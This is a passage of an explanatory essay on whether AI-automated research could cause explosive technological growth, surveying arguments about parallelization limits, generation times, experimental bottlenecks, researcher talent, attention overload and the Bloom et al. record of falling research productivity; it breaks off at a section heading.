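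After AI takes over research, the pace of progress depends heavily on how fast P grows. Suppose that each time technology doubles, steady growth requires twice as much effective research, and developers can run four times as many AI researchers. If P also quadruples, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the standard model. If P rises 2.8-fold, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P only doubles, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes one year and P is the limit from the start, technology in the equation reaches infinity after two years in the first case, after about three years and five months in the second, and never in the third.

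The three outcomes come from Trammell, but the numbers are only illustrations. Nobody knows which outcome to expect, because economists have hardly studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes measuring this with growing teams of AI agents.

Trammell concedes that switching from human to AI researchers could raise P a great deal. New copies start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records. Most of the training that Brooks described would be unnecessary. But that gain comes only once, while the number of AI researchers could keep multiplying. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by choosing better experiments. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, and mainly objects to forecasting its date from past growth rates.

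### More products instead of faster progress

Economists had considered a similar limit long before. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) argues that growth had not risen with the number of researchers because the extra researchers spread out over more products, an explanation that differs from Charles Jones's.

Young found the idea in the work of Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote in 1935 that inventors keep finding different means to the same end. One book Gilfillan consulted had 20 ways to do the job of James Watt's mechanism for guiding a piston rod, and another had 18 radically different methods of contraception. Customers benefit from the choice, but someone has to improve each version separately. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, no product gets better any faster.

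In Young's model, companies do not put all the extra researchers on existing products, because the cost of improving a product rises exponentially with the size of the improvement. If the constant in Young's cost formula is 10, each doubling of the labour used on a product in one period adds 7 percentage points to its quality. A thousand times the labour, or about ten doublings, adds 69 points. Young assumed this cost curve, so it is not evidence that real returns fall so steeply.

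There is a theoretical reason to take the assumption seriously, though. In the earlier post *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell shows that related models without it absurdly imply that an economy could produce unlimited output almost at once by dropping most of its products and moving all its researchers to the few that remained. If that were possible, some country or company would presumably have tried it. Trammell therefore considers a cap on how fast any single product can improve, however many people or AI systems work on it. Under this cap, a fully automated economy could still grow faster and faster, as robots built more robots at an ever higher rate, but it would never reach infinite output in finite time.

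### How long each round takes

Ord reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about crowding. The equations for explosive growth treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in software went straight back into research. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it is always one year, a decade contains only ten generations. Even if each generation squared the system's capability, starting from 2, the result after ten years would still be finite, though it would have 309 digits.

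Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks toward zero. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds, and each doubling also makes the AI systems twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place within four years.

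The rounds must also shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total has no upper limit, although about 12,000 rounds still fit into ten years. The size of each improvement matters little. If each round takes half as long as the one before, a fixed gain per round is enough to reach infinity in a finite time, while rounds of constant length never do, however large the gains.

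If training a new system takes a month, no round can be shorter than that. Solomonoff's series runs as before for five rounds, which take almost three years and eleven months in total. After that, speeds double once a month. They still rise 4,096-fold a year, but the rate of growth no longer increases. A minimum generation time rules out infinite speeds, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects, but still allows enormous gains. Adding researchers lowers the minimum only if they can shorten the critical path of a single round.

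### Research that needs decades of thought

In some fields, the longest chain of dependent steps may consist of thinking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that alignment is such a field. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

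Soares imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them come in separate five-year pieces, which many people can work on at the same time. The other hundred form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AI that matches human abilities is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, too few for the long pieces, even if it makes it possible to finish all the short ones.

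Soares is responding to people who expect talent and money to pour into alignment once such AI is close. Latecomers would add researcher-years but no calendar time. Soares doubts that anyone could have developed general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without years of concentrated thought about basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone sees how to replace it. If alignment needs three conceptual advances like these, five years will not be enough, however many researchers work on it. Soares accepts that other work, such as observing how existing AI systems behave, can be divided among many researchers.

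The 25-year figure is only an illustration. A commenter on the post objected that the historical examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering divides more easily, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. Another commenter replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. Protecting the long pieces is also hard in practice, because nobody can be sure what they are. Researchers may have to do many of the short pieces before they learn which long questions matter.

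### Faster thinkers, better tools and the historical record

Soares's argument is much weaker if the latecomers think faster than people. An AI researcher fifty times as fast as a human, like those in Greenblatt and Lifland's AutomatedCorp, could do 25 years of thinking in six months. A company with no useful work for more copies could also use its chips to run fewer copies faster, as far as the hardware allows. The benefit of doing this grows as crowding gets worse.

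The difficulty for alignment is that the fast thinkers would be the systems whose goals are in doubt. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that developers work in stages, using AI they can already align to work out how to align the next, more capable system. This works only if each alignment method is ready before the system that needs it, which may require developers to agree to wait.

Better tools can also raise the limit on how many researchers can work at once. Trammell thinks this parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers held back progress more than the limit did. That would remain true if AI systems improved simulators and methods of coordination as quickly as their own numbers grew.

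Defenders of the standard equation can also point out that a constant power of S has fitted past research reasonably well. Trammell agrees that estimates like Forethought's are informative, because if AI software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, a loop running on fixed inputs would not explode in either model.

But we can't tell where the ceiling is from a good fit to data below it. If a field can absorb a million researchers, growth from 10,000 to 50,000 looks exactly as it would with no ceiling. A limit that set in gradually, like duplication, would show up earlier as a falling λ, but a sharp one would not. Economists have never tested the equation on anything like the jump to the millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate.

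## The case that experiments and other slow steps set the pace

Even researchers who never get in one another's way have to wait for results. To test a new battery, a laboratory has to build it, then charge and discharge it for months to see how quickly it wears out, however fast the researchers think. Several growth economists think most research is like this. They expect that when thinking is plentiful, the steps that are still slow will hold research up instead.

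Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. Any of the four can be the bottleneck. Their formula multiplies the productivities of the stages, so one very unproductive stage makes the whole process unproductive, but a tenfold gain at any stage makes the whole process ten times as productive. Other economists think this overstates the benefit of improving a single stage, because a laboratory with ten times as many good designs and the same test benches can't test them all.

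The stricter view goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the slow ones come to dominate it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), conclude that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of people's remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. The same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI also automates research.

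### Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do a share γ of them, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. If r is the output at a single task, then

rate of progress = c × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

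Here c depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The bottleneck parameter θ, which is below zero, determines how much the slowest tasks count. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to 100. If θ were 1, their combined output would be the ordinary average, 50.5. At θ = −1 it is 1.98, and as θ falls toward minus infinity it approaches 1, the output of the slower task. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

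The laboratory divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make the most progress. If its machines get slightly better, research speeds up by the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of research spending. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Making the machines 10 percent better would therefore speed up research by a little over 3 percent, because the laboratory could get the same work from them for about a tenth less and spend the savings on all its tasks. This estimate is optimistic, because that third also pays for buildings and materials.

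Improving the machines further brings smaller and smaller returns. If machines account for a third of spending and θ is −1, making them 100 times as good would roughly double the speed of research, and making them infinitely good would multiply it by 2.25. If AI does only half of the non-labour work, and the rest still requires telescopes, reagents and electricity, infinitely able AI would raise the speed by 44 percent.

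In the limit where machines become infinitely good at a share γ of the tasks, the speed rises by a factor of

(1 − γ)^(−(θ−1)/θ)

This version of the formula applies if the machines start out barely cheaper than people, so that their share of spending equals their share of tasks. If they are already much cheaper, their share of spending is smaller and replaces γ. The further gain is also smaller, because the laboratory already has part of it.

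| Share of tasks that machines do infinitely well | Speedup under the strictest bottleneck | Speedup at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In the first row, half the tasks cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half and put twice as many people on each. Under the strictest bottleneck, research moves at the speed of its slowest task, so doubling the staff on the remaining tasks doubles output. At θ = −1, research works like a series of steps done one after another, as in Amdahl's law. Half the steps now take no time and the rest take half as long, so the whole series takes a quarter of the time.

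Both results assume that more money speeds up the remaining tasks, because the model measures progress per dollar, not per year. Doubling the budget doesn't make cells grow twice as fast. If more money can't speed up the remaining tasks, infinitely good machines at half the tasks double the speed at θ = −1 and add nothing under the strictest bottleneck. With such machines at 90 percent of the tasks, the speedup at θ = −1 is 10 times instead of 100. Crowding among the people who move to the remaining tasks would also reduce the gain. Bottlenecks can therefore limit progress per year much more than the table implies.

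### Why the last tasks matter most

Raising the share of tasks that machines do from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the speed of research by another four at θ = −1, although it adds only a twentieth of the work. This is why Benjamin Jones thinks the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. Infinitely able machines would make research 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, 9 times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over nine-tenths.

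At θ = −1, AI therefore cannot produce a tenfold speedup, which Jones uses as the definition of transformative AI, until it can do about half of the research tasks people do now. This holds even with Amodei's millions of AI geniuses. But if AI took over 80 percent of those tasks, machines ten times as good as today's would be enough.

The answer should differ by field. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments and may speed up only modestly.

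Uneven progress creates a second problem, which Jones calls the "double bottleneck". People use the results of different fields together, so slow progress in some fields limits the benefit of fast progress in others. For example, someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease.

Estimates of θ indicate how strong these bottlenecks are in practice. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. However, their data come from differences among the people on research teams, so they do not directly show what happens when a machine becomes a million times better at a task. Jones also offers an informal test, looking at tasks where this has already happened. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert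 by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

### Infinite software and slow explosions

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole American economy. They first work out where its past productivity growth came from. This requires knowing when machines took over each task, which no statistical office records, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023.

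Given these dates, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate it estimated, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

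For the future, they first suppose that AI makes software, about 2 percent of the economy, infinitely productive and changes nothing else. Output would rise by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all mental work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75. The conclusion that the gains are small therefore depends on σ being low.

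These gains are also smaller than Benjamin Jones's formula would give. At σ = 0.5 and a share of one third, Jones and Tonetti get a factor of 1.5, while Benjamin Jones gets 2.25. His figure is higher because he assumes the freed resources move to the tasks that are still slow, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave those tasks as they were.

Their simulations also include research. As technology improves, machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which leads to more ideas and further automation. In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the main version, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time.

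In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In figures Charles Jones showed in May 2026, growth is slightly faster, at 13 percent in 2040.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. On the slower path, nobody could tell these two cases apart for the next 75 years, so even good evidence about the coming decades might not show whether machines will ever do the last tasks.

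### From invention to use

Some slow steps come after the research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread as other technologies have, through stages that each take time. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, uses legal work to illustrate the stages. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the technology has spread only when law firms generally use the tool. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan adds a stage in which people adapt to the product, and stresses that a model's good scores don't show that a product built on it is useful.

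Companies often learn how a product fails by letting people use it. When failures can kill, companies have to start small and expand only as the safety record improves. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American military research agency, held a driverless race in 2005. More engineers could have fixed each fault sooner, but the cars would still have had to drive enough miles to reveal it.

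This argument is strongest for research that needs feedback from the public. It matters less when the researchers are also the customers, because an AI company can start using a better coding system the day training ends.

### Will the slow tasks stay slow?

Critics of these models mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the remaining tasks will stay slow. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once no necessary task needs a person, it hardly matters how badly machines substitute for people. The results of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also depend on how fast machines take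 over the remaining tasks.

Charles Jones answers the critics with the examples of self-driving cars and radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Both examples show how long the last part of a job can take to automate, but they began with systems built for a single purpose, whereas the critics are betting on systems that can learn many tasks at once.

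The bottleneck economists' argument is stronger for research, because an experiment may take just as long after a robot replaces the laboratory technician. *Bayesian Investor* also predicts that other limits, such as energy, will remain after machines have replaced human labour.

Another reply is that people redesign their work around whatever has become easy. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website argues that companies have built their processes around people, that they benefit from automation only once they rethink those processes, and that change can then be abrupt. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) adds that inventors have the strongest incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, regardless of where the bottleneck is.

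Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some redesign of tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model counts each new method as a gain in productivity at the same task, so its historical data already include seventy years of such changes. It does not allow for dropping a task altogether, as a laboratory would if a simulation made an experiment unnecessary. New tools can also create work. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important tasks.

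Redesign can take decades too. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2025) points out that electricity changed manufacturing only after companies had redesigned their factories. But he accepts that AI could help with the slow steps by choosing better experiments and analysing the results.

The critics' third objection is to the estimates of λ and β from past decades. Coey doubts that they will still apply, because AI may help scientists choose what to try, which would raise λ, and combine earlier work, which would lower β. Jones and Tonetti also treat AI as better machinery, although in software it increasingly resembles an additional worker. If companies can add such workers as easily as they add chips, the slow growth of human labour is no longer the limit. Coey concedes that it is easier to suggest these changes than to model them.

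Jones and Tonetti use the history of computers to argue for a low σ. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their income on them. This is good evidence about past computers, but those computers could not take over most of a programmer's job.

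The economists' broadest evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that electrification, antibiotics, computers and many instruments that automated parts of research all arrived in that period, and none of them changed the long-run rate. Growth might have slowed without them, so the steady rate does not show that they achieved little. Charles Jones allows that AI may only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, but he thinks it is more likely to change the economy profoundly over about 25 years.

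## The case that talent and attention are limited

A laboratory with ten times the staff could gain little, even if every newcomer had a separate project and an available test bench. Most of the newcomers may be less able than the existing staff, and nobody may have time to read what they write. Some people who hold this view also argue that a field can grow so large that extra researchers slow it down.

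### A few researchers write most of the papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of each author in an index of chemistry papers and a history of physics. The number of authors with n publications was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 people who wrote one paper, about 25 wrote two, 11 wrote three and one wrote ten. If this rule, Lotka's law, holds exactly, about 61 percent of authors write only one paper.

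The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. Under this rule, 10 people write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people write half in a field of 10,000. If only this core mattered, a hundred times as many researchers would make a field progress ten times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

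Price's square-root rule follows from Lotka's law only if the most productive author writes more papers as the field grows. In a field of 10,000 authors, that person would have to write about 6,000 papers. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that the top 100 authors write about 19 percent of the total, and that it takes about 750 authors to reach half. Paul Nicholls tested the rule on many sets of real author counts and found in 1988 that it fit them badly.

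Extra researchers can be useful even if output is unequal. If one newcomer in a hundred turns out to be exceptional, and nobody can tell in advance which one, ten times as many newcomers bring ten times as many exceptional people. Talent limits growth only if the best people are already in the field. Some of the inequality may also come from training. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, find that graduates of the top eight American doctoral programmes in economics produce 60 to 75 percent more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools.

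Ordinary researchers might also matter because the great ones build on their work. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset made this claim in 1930, and the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They found that even little-known physicists mostly cited a small number of eminent ones, and suggested that physics could manage with fewer people. Critics replied that reference lists leave out much of what a paper depends on, such as routine measurements and standard techniques. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff later found that the most cited papers cite other highly cited papers more heavily than average papers do. This supports the Coles, but it also relies on incomplete reference lists.

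### A growing profession recruits less able people

The best people may already be in the field if those most suited to research tend to enter it first. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how far this has lowered the average ability of American researchers as the field has grown. By the paper's count, researchers rose from 0.6 percent of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017.

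Nobody records research ability, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in their ability at research and at other graduate work, and they choose the career that suits them best. If a growing profession takes in weaker people while keeping its strong ones, its members' earnings should become more unequal, and researchers' earnings did. Ekerdt and Wu also followed individual graduates from one survey to the next between 2010 and 2015. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

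In the model that best fits these facts, researchers' average ability falls by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. With data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate a fall of 52.6 percent. Almost all of the fall comes from the rise in the share of workers with a college education, from about 10 percent to 37 percent. The share of graduates who became researchers shrank, which slightly raised the average.

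The number of researchers rose about sixfold over the period while productivity growth did not rise, so each researcher now adds about a sixth as much to growth. If the average researcher is now half as able, a researcher of constant ability adds about a third as much. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured would then be about half as large as they found. In the idea production function, with λ at 1 and productivity growing by 1.5 percent a year, correcting for ability lowers β from about 1.7 to 0.9. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the predicted long-run growth rate rises from 0.58 to 1.08 percent.

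Bloom and colleagues measure the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages, but Ekerdt and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the problem. If every educated worker became half as able and earned half as much, research spending and the average wage would both halve, so the measured number of researchers would stay the same.

The weakest part of the method is its assumption that selection explains the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates. If employers began to pay more for the same difference in ability, the method overestimates the fall in ability. According to Ekerdt and Wu's sensitivity figures, if the rise in inequality were a tenth smaller, the estimated fall would be about 15 percent smaller.

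Other evidence also suggests a fall, but can't confirm its size. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young Americans that began in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 40 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that differences in experience may explain part of this.

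This effect depends on researchers' share of the workforce, whereas the crowding that λ describes depends on their number. A country whose population doubled could double its researchers without hiring less talented people. Adding identical AI copies need not lower average talent either, though the copies may duplicate one another's work.

### Too many papers to read

A researcher who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only a five-hundredth of one that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that too many papers can keep good ideas from spreading. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so authors learn to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and when many arrive in quick succession, they can interrupt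 one another's spread so that none gets far.

Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations and the less cited half received 44 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent and the less cited half just over 20 percent. The 50 most cited papers also change less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

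In small fields, a paper that ends up among the most cited 0.1 percent typically takes nine years to get there, as readers gradually find it through other papers' references. In the largest fields, such a paper typically gets there in less than a year, and papers that don't attract attention at once rarely get it later.

Chu and Evans also measure disruption. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on, which suggests that it has replaced them. They report the share of a field's papers that score in the top 5 percent of the whole dataset, and multiplying that share by the size of the field gives the number of such papers.

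| Papers published in the field in a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 percent | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 percent | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 percent | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, as if λ were about 0.4. Between the last two rows, the equivalent λ is only about 0.2. Returns diminish steeply, but the total still rises, so the figures don't show that extra papers slow a field down. The figures are also for papers, not researchers, and the number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers.

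Citations are a poor measure of progress. The most cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure small quantities of protein. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet as Chu and Evans concede, hardly anyone would say the field has stagnated. The top papers may stay the same only because everyone still uses the same good methods. Disruption scores can also fall simply because papers have longer reference lists, which give later authors more chances to cite something on them.

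Large fields may also be settled because they are old. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself over time and control for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. That is little more than a third of the effect suggested by simply comparing small and large fields. They admit that they can't directly rule out that fields first settle on a fruitful set of ideas and then grow as a result. But they also find that the same author cites the most famous papers more often when the field is larger, which suggests that the change in habits isn't limited to new generations of researchers.

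The attention problem should be smaller where results are easy to check. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the argument very plausible for new theories, but makes an exception for tools that a single laboratory can test. CRISPR and deep learning both spread quickly through very large fields. Large fields can also split into smaller ones whose members read each other's work, and Chu and Evans's subject categories are too broad to detect this. AI systems could read far more than people do, so they might avoid the limit on reading, but they would still have to decide which new ideas to follow up.

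### Longer training and narrower expertise

New researchers also have to learn what earlier ones discovered, and there is more to learn every year. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Benjamin Jones argues that they respond by studying longer and specialising more. Specialists then need one another's skills. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

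Jones studied 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. At that pace, inventors half a century later would start 3.3 years older and lose almost a tenth of a 35-year career. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) adds that the loss is greater if people are most inventive when young. The average number of inventors per patent also rose, from 1.73 to 2.33. If each inventor still contributed to as many patents as before, the same number of inventors would produce about a quarter fewer patents.

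Fields with more accumulated knowledge have larger teams and narrower specialists, but people in them start inventing at about the same age as those in other fields. Jones attributes this to people being able to choose their field. Few would accept many extra years of study for the same expected income, so in fields with more to learn, they learn a smaller part of the subject instead.

In growth models, the burden of knowledge acts like the fishing-out parameter β, so it can explain a slowdown over time but not a low λ. The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* objects that other explanations fit the slowdown equally well, such as scientific institutions wasting the extra money or ideas meeting more obstacles on the way to becoming products. AI copies would largely avoid the burden because they start out fully trained.

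### Racing for credit

Crowding can also make researchers hurry. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, the team that publishes second gets 21 percent fewer citations than the first, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects the work, using a public database that scores how well each published structure fits the experimental data.

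They first predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using facts available before the project began. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. Proteins at the 90th percentile were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Researchers finished work on them more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

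Hill and Stein found a weaker link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work among publicly funded groups whose task was to map many kinds of protein, and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that important proteins being harder to work on is not the whole explanation for the link. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed they had strong competition.

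Later teams made up most of the lost quality, so the main waste was repeated work. Hill and Stein estimate that it has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, enough to pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures at about $120,000 each. But other researchers got a first version of the important structures sooner. How much of this would apply to AI researchers depends on who runs them. Copies working for one company would have no careers to protect, but rival companies would still have a reason to rush.

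## Long-run records of researcher numbers and progress

All four positions have to fit the fact that, over the past century, rich countries employed more and more researchers while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. Bloom and colleagues assembled the most detailed record of this, published as a working paper in 2017 and in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The record is good evidence that progress per researcher has fallen, but much weaker evidence about what a sudden surge in researchers would do.

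### How Bloom and colleagues count researchers and progress

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 10 breeders raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and 40 breeders later raise it by the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

They usually divide research spending by a wage, the average income of men with at least four years of college. If they adjusted only for consumer prices, the same number of researchers would look like a growing research effort, because wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer. For the whole American economy, they measure spending as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

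The measure of progress depends on the field. For the economy, it is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For crops, it is the harvest per acre, and for drugs, it is the number of new drugs American regulators approve. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues use years of life saved. Because nobody records research spending by disease, they use the number of scientific papers to measure research effort.

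| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Progress per unit of effort fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971 to 2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer (papers on clinical trials) | 1975 to 2006 | 14 | 5 |
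| Heart disease (papers on clinical trials) | 1968 to 2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 4 | 9 |

In the first row, research productivity fell 41-fold, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. The rest of the fall comes from growth slowing by a factor of less than two. At this pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

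Some results depend heavily on what counts as research. The crop figures count only research on better seeds. If research on pesticides and crop protection is included, the fall in research productivity for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and cotton shows a rise instead of a fall. For cancer, the fall is only 1.2-fold if all papers on the disease are counted, not just those on clinical trials. Research can also get easier for a while, as it did for cancer, where years of life saved per paper rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

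The company data are broader but less convincing. Averaged over several measures of growth, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year, and fewer than 5 percent of the companies kept it roughly constant. But companies often go public while they are growing fast, and most would slow down later whatever happened to their research.

### The calculation for Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, disputes the paper's conclusion but calls Moore's law perhaps the paper's most compelling evidence.

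Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings, which multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Over the same years, effective research effort rose 18-fold. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors would have been doubling every 40 days. It was still doubling every two years. This is the basis for the published abstract's statement that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

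The β of about 0.2 for chips follows directly. If λ is 1, the rising difficulty of the problems must have exactly cancelled the 18-fold increase in researchers, so

3,000,000^β = 18, which gives β = 0.19

Each doubling therefore makes the next one about 14 percent harder. That sounds mild, but it compounds over 21 doublings.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues include 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, and they try several ways of excluding these firms' work on other products. The industry-wide results range from 8 to 26, for a β between 0.14 and 0.22. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but only because Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

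### Why the record reveals only a ratio

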